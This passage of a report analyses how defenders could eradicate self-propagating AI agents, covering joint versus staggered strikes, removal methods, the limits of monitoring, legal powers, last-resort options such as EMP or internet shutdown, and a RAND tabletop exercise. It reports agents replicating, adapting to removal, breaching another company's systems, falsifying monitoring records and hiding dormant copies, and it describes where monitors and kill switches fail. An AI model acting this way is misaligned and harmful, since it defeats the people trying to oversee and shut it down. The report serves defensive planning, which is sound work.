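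Some sources cannot be closed completely. A public library can withdraw a model's weights, but people and agents that have already downloaded them will keep their copies. Closing a source can also warn whoever controls it. Defenders can patch machines early without revealing much, because companies routinely do so, but an arrest or the seizure of an operator's server should normally happen at the same time as the main strike.

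### Preparing methods that fail for different reasons

Each removal method should target a different thing the agents need. Model providers could close accounts, hosting firms could wipe servers, and internet providers could quarantine infected customers. Ideally the methods would not all depend on companies in one country, because agents could then escape them all by moving abroad.

Defenders should avoid trying these methods one at a time on the live population, because an agent can adapt without any selection over generations. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), researchers asked agents to keep a service running while an outside process kept removing its copies. One agent first tried to restore the number of copies, then recognised that this was futile and switched to a different strategy within the same run.

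For the same reason, defenders would do better to keep their best method in reserve until the others are ready. Refuges kept Bt cotton effective for Arizona's eradication campaign, and defenders could similarly keep a removal method effective by testing it only on captured copies of the agent.

### Striking at once

Suppose an agent has 10,000 copies, the number of copies doubles every five days, and defenders have three independent methods that each remove 95% of the copies. If defenders use all three on day 0, an average of 1.25 copies survive (10,000 × 0.05³), and there is a 29% chance that none do.

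If they instead use one method on each of days 0, 10 and 20, the population falls to 500, grows to 2,000, falls to 100, grows to 400 and falls to 20. By day 20, the 1.25 survivors of the joint strike would also have grown to 20 on average. The averages match because growth and removal both multiply the population, and the order of multiplication does not affect the result. The plans differ greatly in other ways:

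| Plan | Average number of copies after any strike on day 20 | New copies made by then | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods on day 0 | 20 | About 19 | 29% |
| One method on each of days 0, 10 and 20 | 20 | About 1,800 | Less than one in a million |
| All three methods on day 20 | 20 | About 150,000 | Less than one in a million |

For the joint strike on day 0, the average of 20 combines a 29% chance of no copies with a 71% chance of about 28. If those 28 descend from copies that survived by luck, repeating the strike would leave an average of 0.0035 copies.

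The more new copies the agents make, the greater the risk of evasive variants. If one new copy in 10,000 can evade one of the methods, the chance that at least one such copy appears by day 20 is about 0.2% after a joint strike on day 0 and about 16% with staggered strikes. If defenders wait until day 20 to strike, about 15 such copies will appear on average.

Staggering also gives survivors ten days after each strike to work out what happened and share it. If this warning reduced the second and third methods from 95% effective to 80%, the number of copies left on day 20 under the staggered plan would be 320 instead of 20.

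### Whether to wait until everything is ready

The example assumes that all three methods are ready on day 0. If they are not, the expected number of survivors doubles with every five days of preparation. The chance that a joint strike removes every copy falls from 29% to 8% after five days and 0.7% after ten.

When only one method is ready, defenders must choose whether to use it now or wait for the others. If survivors learned nothing, using it immediately would be better, because staggered strikes would leave the same number of copies on average as a joint strike on day 20 but allow only about 1,800 new copies instead of 150,000. The reason to wait is that the first strike could teach survivors to evade the later methods. If this made those methods only 80% effective, waiting would leave 20 copies on day 20 instead of 320, but the agents would have nearly three weeks to do harm while their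 population grew to 160,000.

Acting early on incomplete knowledge makes most sense when the agents are already causing serious harm, when their population doubles faster than defenders can prepare, or when the available method reveals little to them. It also makes sense if the agents are still in only one network, because a full map would then add little. Waiting makes more sense if the remaining methods will be ready within about one doubling time and the agents have shown that they learn from failure.

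Defenders can sometimes slow the spread while they prepare. If patching stretched the doubling time from five days to ten, there would be 40,000 copies on day 20 instead of 160,000, and a joint strike would leave five on average.

Someone also has to decide whether a campaign is justified. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that OpenAI has adopted a default for its own systems. When its monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the agent's activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI introduced the rule after its agents broke into the systems of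 Hugging Face, and says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before that breach.

This kind of default suits measures that are easy to reverse. Pausing a harmless agent for an hour does little harm, while wiping thousands of customers' servers by mistake could do more damage than the self-propagating agents would.

### Copies that every method misses

Now suppose that none of the three methods works on 100 of the 10,000 copies, perhaps because nobody can contact the owners of the machines they run on. Those 100 copies will grow to 10,000 in about 33 days whether defenders strike all at once or in stages. Defenders can no longer remove every copy without finding those 100.

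Ordinary tests could easily miss such a group, because each method would still remove about 94% of the whole population instead of 95%. Only a check for copies that escaped all three methods would reveal it. Since these copies make up 1% of the population, defenders would again need to sample about 300 copies, or more if these are harder to find than the rest.

A fourth method that works only on the reachable copies would reduce the expected survivors from about 101 to 100. Finding and removing half of the 100 unreachable copies would delay the population's return by five days, and removing 90 would delay it by about 17. After the main strike, effort should therefore go into finding the unreachable copies and learning what they depend on.

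The search should use a different signal from the strike. If the strike relied on account records, the search could look for unexplained load on graphics processors or repeated use of the same passwords. It doesn't have to find every copy at once. At this rate of growth, a copy makes a new one about every seven days, so the population will shrink if copies run for less than a week on average before defenders remove them.

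In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the response similarly. Containment limits what agents can do by cutting off computing, networks or power, and neutralisation then eliminates them. He argues that if defenders lift the restrictions before neutralisation is complete, they are roughly back where they started. He suggests restarting data centres in a restricted "safe mode" until someone has checked them.

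### How long to keep watching

A month without detections after the strike would be weak evidence that every copy was gone. If defenders can notice a population only once it reaches 100 copies, a single survivor that doubles every five days will stay unnoticed for about 33 days. Gruetzemacher warns that agents might also leave dormant copies that restart when restrictions end, and defenders could not use a doubling time to predict when those would appear.

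Before starting a shutdown, defenders need to secure the money and legal authority to monitor for surviving copies afterward. FireEye could afford to keep up its effort against the Srizbi botnet for only two weeks, while teams that clear rats from islands usually keep monitoring for about two years. If copies reappear, comparing them with earlier samples will help show whether the same methods are worth repeating.

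### Who can act

No single organisation controls everything that agents need. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that once a replicating population has spread between organisations, no party has the authority to shut it down in all of them. The table compares each actor's options against an agent that rents its model and against one that runs an open model on machines it has taken over.

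| Actor | Agent that rents its model and server | Agent that runs an open model on captured machines |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Can close its accounts, until it finds another provider | Can do almost nothing |
| Hosting firms | Can wipe its server | Can remove only copies on their own machines |
| Payment services | Can stop it from paying its bills | Have little effect if it pays for nothing |
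| Internet providers | Can block its traffic, though few of its servers are on home connections | Can stop it from spreading, but it keeps running |
| Device makers | Have little effect | Can remove it through an update, if the device still receives updates |
| Police and courts | Can order companies in their own country to act | Can authorise clean-up, mostly within their own country |

To shut down agents that rent their models, providers would have to act together. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* recommends strict identity checks by cloud companies, financial services and online work platforms, which would make it harder for an agent to open replacement accounts. These checks would have to be in place before the campaign starts.

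Monitoring by model providers is still unreliable. Scribner reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, it missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. Some companies are building tools to stop agents on their own systems. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs, but it cannot stop a copy that runs elsewhere on credentials nobody knows about.

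Internet providers and device makers have the most useful powers against agents that have their own weights. Quarantine by an internet provider was the most effective clean-up method in the Mirai trial. Device makers could reach many machines with one update, but cheap household devices often stop receiving updates early or never get any. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Such chips could eventually deny agents the most powerful hardware, but they would not affect the billions of devices already in use.

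Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps, from the mildest to the most drastic, and give a reason why each might fail:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer or the company using the agent | The agent hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnecting it and cancelling its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
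| Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies already run on other people's machines |
| Shutting down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Forced disconnection from the network | Internet companies | Defenders miss one of many connections, or lack clear legal powers |
| Cutting the electricity | The power company or government | Backup generators keep running, or the agent moves abroad |

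A population of self-propagating agents has, by definition, already defeated the third step. The failures can also share a cause, since an agent that falsifies its monitoring records could keep both its developer and the authorities from noticing a problem. Colgan and colleagues consider only agents that could not quickly restart elsewhere, so the difficulties they describe arise even in the easier cases.

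### Legal powers to clean private machines

A hosting firm can usually shut down a customer's server under its terms of service, but police generally need a court's permission to delete software from someone else's computer.

In the United States, a 2016 change to the rules of criminal procedure lets a judge issue a single warrant for remote access to hacked computers in five or more court districts. In 2021 the FBI obtained a warrant to delete backdoors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers without first asking the owners. It did not patch the flaw that hackers had used to install the backdoors. A similar operation against self-propagating agents could leave the cleaned machines open to reinfection.

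The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes a more recent case. With court authorisation, US agencies and foreign partners removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, including hacked websites, and seized US web domains criminals had used to control it. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. To help clean these up, the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers and emergency response teams to identify infected systems and notify victims. Even with a warrant, the operation relied partly on private companies and the machines' owners.

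These powers would be even harder to use against AI agents. Police used update channels against Emotet and Qakbot, but an agent that takes no outside instructions would have no such channel. Police would have to get into each machine some other way or persuade its owner to act. A US warrant also gives no authority over machines abroad. The agent in the Palisade experiment spread to three more countries in under three hours, faster than most courts could coordinate even if they agreed on a response.

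Electricity is no easier to cut off. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut power to a rogue AI system quickly today. If private companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. Backup power is another obstacle, since it kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

### Options of last resort

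*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three ways the United States could act alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. Vermeer finds none of them reliable.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse roughly tenfold, and the large data centres that defenders would most want to disable may be among the best shielded. The pulses could cripple power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for an attack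 and retaliate.

The second option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer examines three ways to do it: withdrawing the routes that the largest networks advertise, disabling the servers at the top of the domain name system, and disconnecting the exchange points and undersea cables that carry the most traffic. The first would be difficult because many of the largest networks are outside the US, and the third because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the domain name system might be easier, because nine of its 12 top-level operators are based in the US and the others are in allied countries. But most lookups would still work for about a day using stored records, and a capable agent might not need domain names at all.

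Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agents. Defenders would then have to remove them without using the internet to coordinate, while hospitals, banks and emergency services struggled with the same outage.

Vermeer considers the third option, AI tools, relatively more promising but highly speculative. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread through networks and delete the rogue system. It could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to use whatever computing power it could find. But to be effective, the hunter/killer AI might need nearly as much independence as its target, and people could lose control of it too. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across machines and use up the computing power the rogue system needs.

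Digital vermin would also be self-propagating agents, and they would have to modify themselves to keep up with their opponent. Vermeer suggests building in a kill switch for use after the crisis. However, any copy that had lost its kill switch would survive when the switch was used and pass on the defect, so selection would work against the defenders a second time.

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, thinks such tools would be more useful for finding and removing agents after containment, because they do not immediately cut off power, networks or computing. People would also have more time to supervise the tools then. Neither he nor Vermeer reports a test of one.

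Vermeer's pessimism applies only to global actions that one country could take without lengthy coordination. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres. He concludes that planning with other countries in advance could make better options available, and that the lack of a reliable response makes prevention more important. For the populations considered here, in which most copies might do limited harm, all three of his global options would probably do more harm than they prevented.

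### A rehearsal with officials

RAND has also tested how people might make these decisions, by running the same two-hour exercise with four groups (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played senior members of the National Security Council. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading worldwide.

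The participants' choices depended above all on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible. A wrong guess could therefore leave defenders without the partner they most needed. During a week of uncertainty, agents that double every five days would multiply by about 2.6.

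They did identify some measures worth taking regardless of who was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening defences at critical infrastructure. These would be natural first steps for a campaign that has to begin before the map is complete.

Participants in all four groups wanted to shut down particular systems but doubted that the government could do it. They lacked a list of the systems most at risk, a way to coordinate quickly with the companies that ran them, and a plan prepared in advance. One group realised that the agents might have compromised ordinary communications, so defenders would need a separate, trusted channel. Without one, the agents in a real campaign could read about the shutdown before it happened.

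Two of the groups also discussed what to tell the public. Some participants wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, but others objected that this could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Some participants also worried about the security and civil rights implications of building remote shutdown switches into many products. Such switches would also be useful to attackers.

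The exercise recorded opinions about an invented crisis and did not test whether any response would work. RAND wrote the scenario so that the agents had already spread widely by the second round, which helps explain why many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. None of the groups had a prepared plan. Smith and colleagues intend to give one to future groups and ask them to criticise it.
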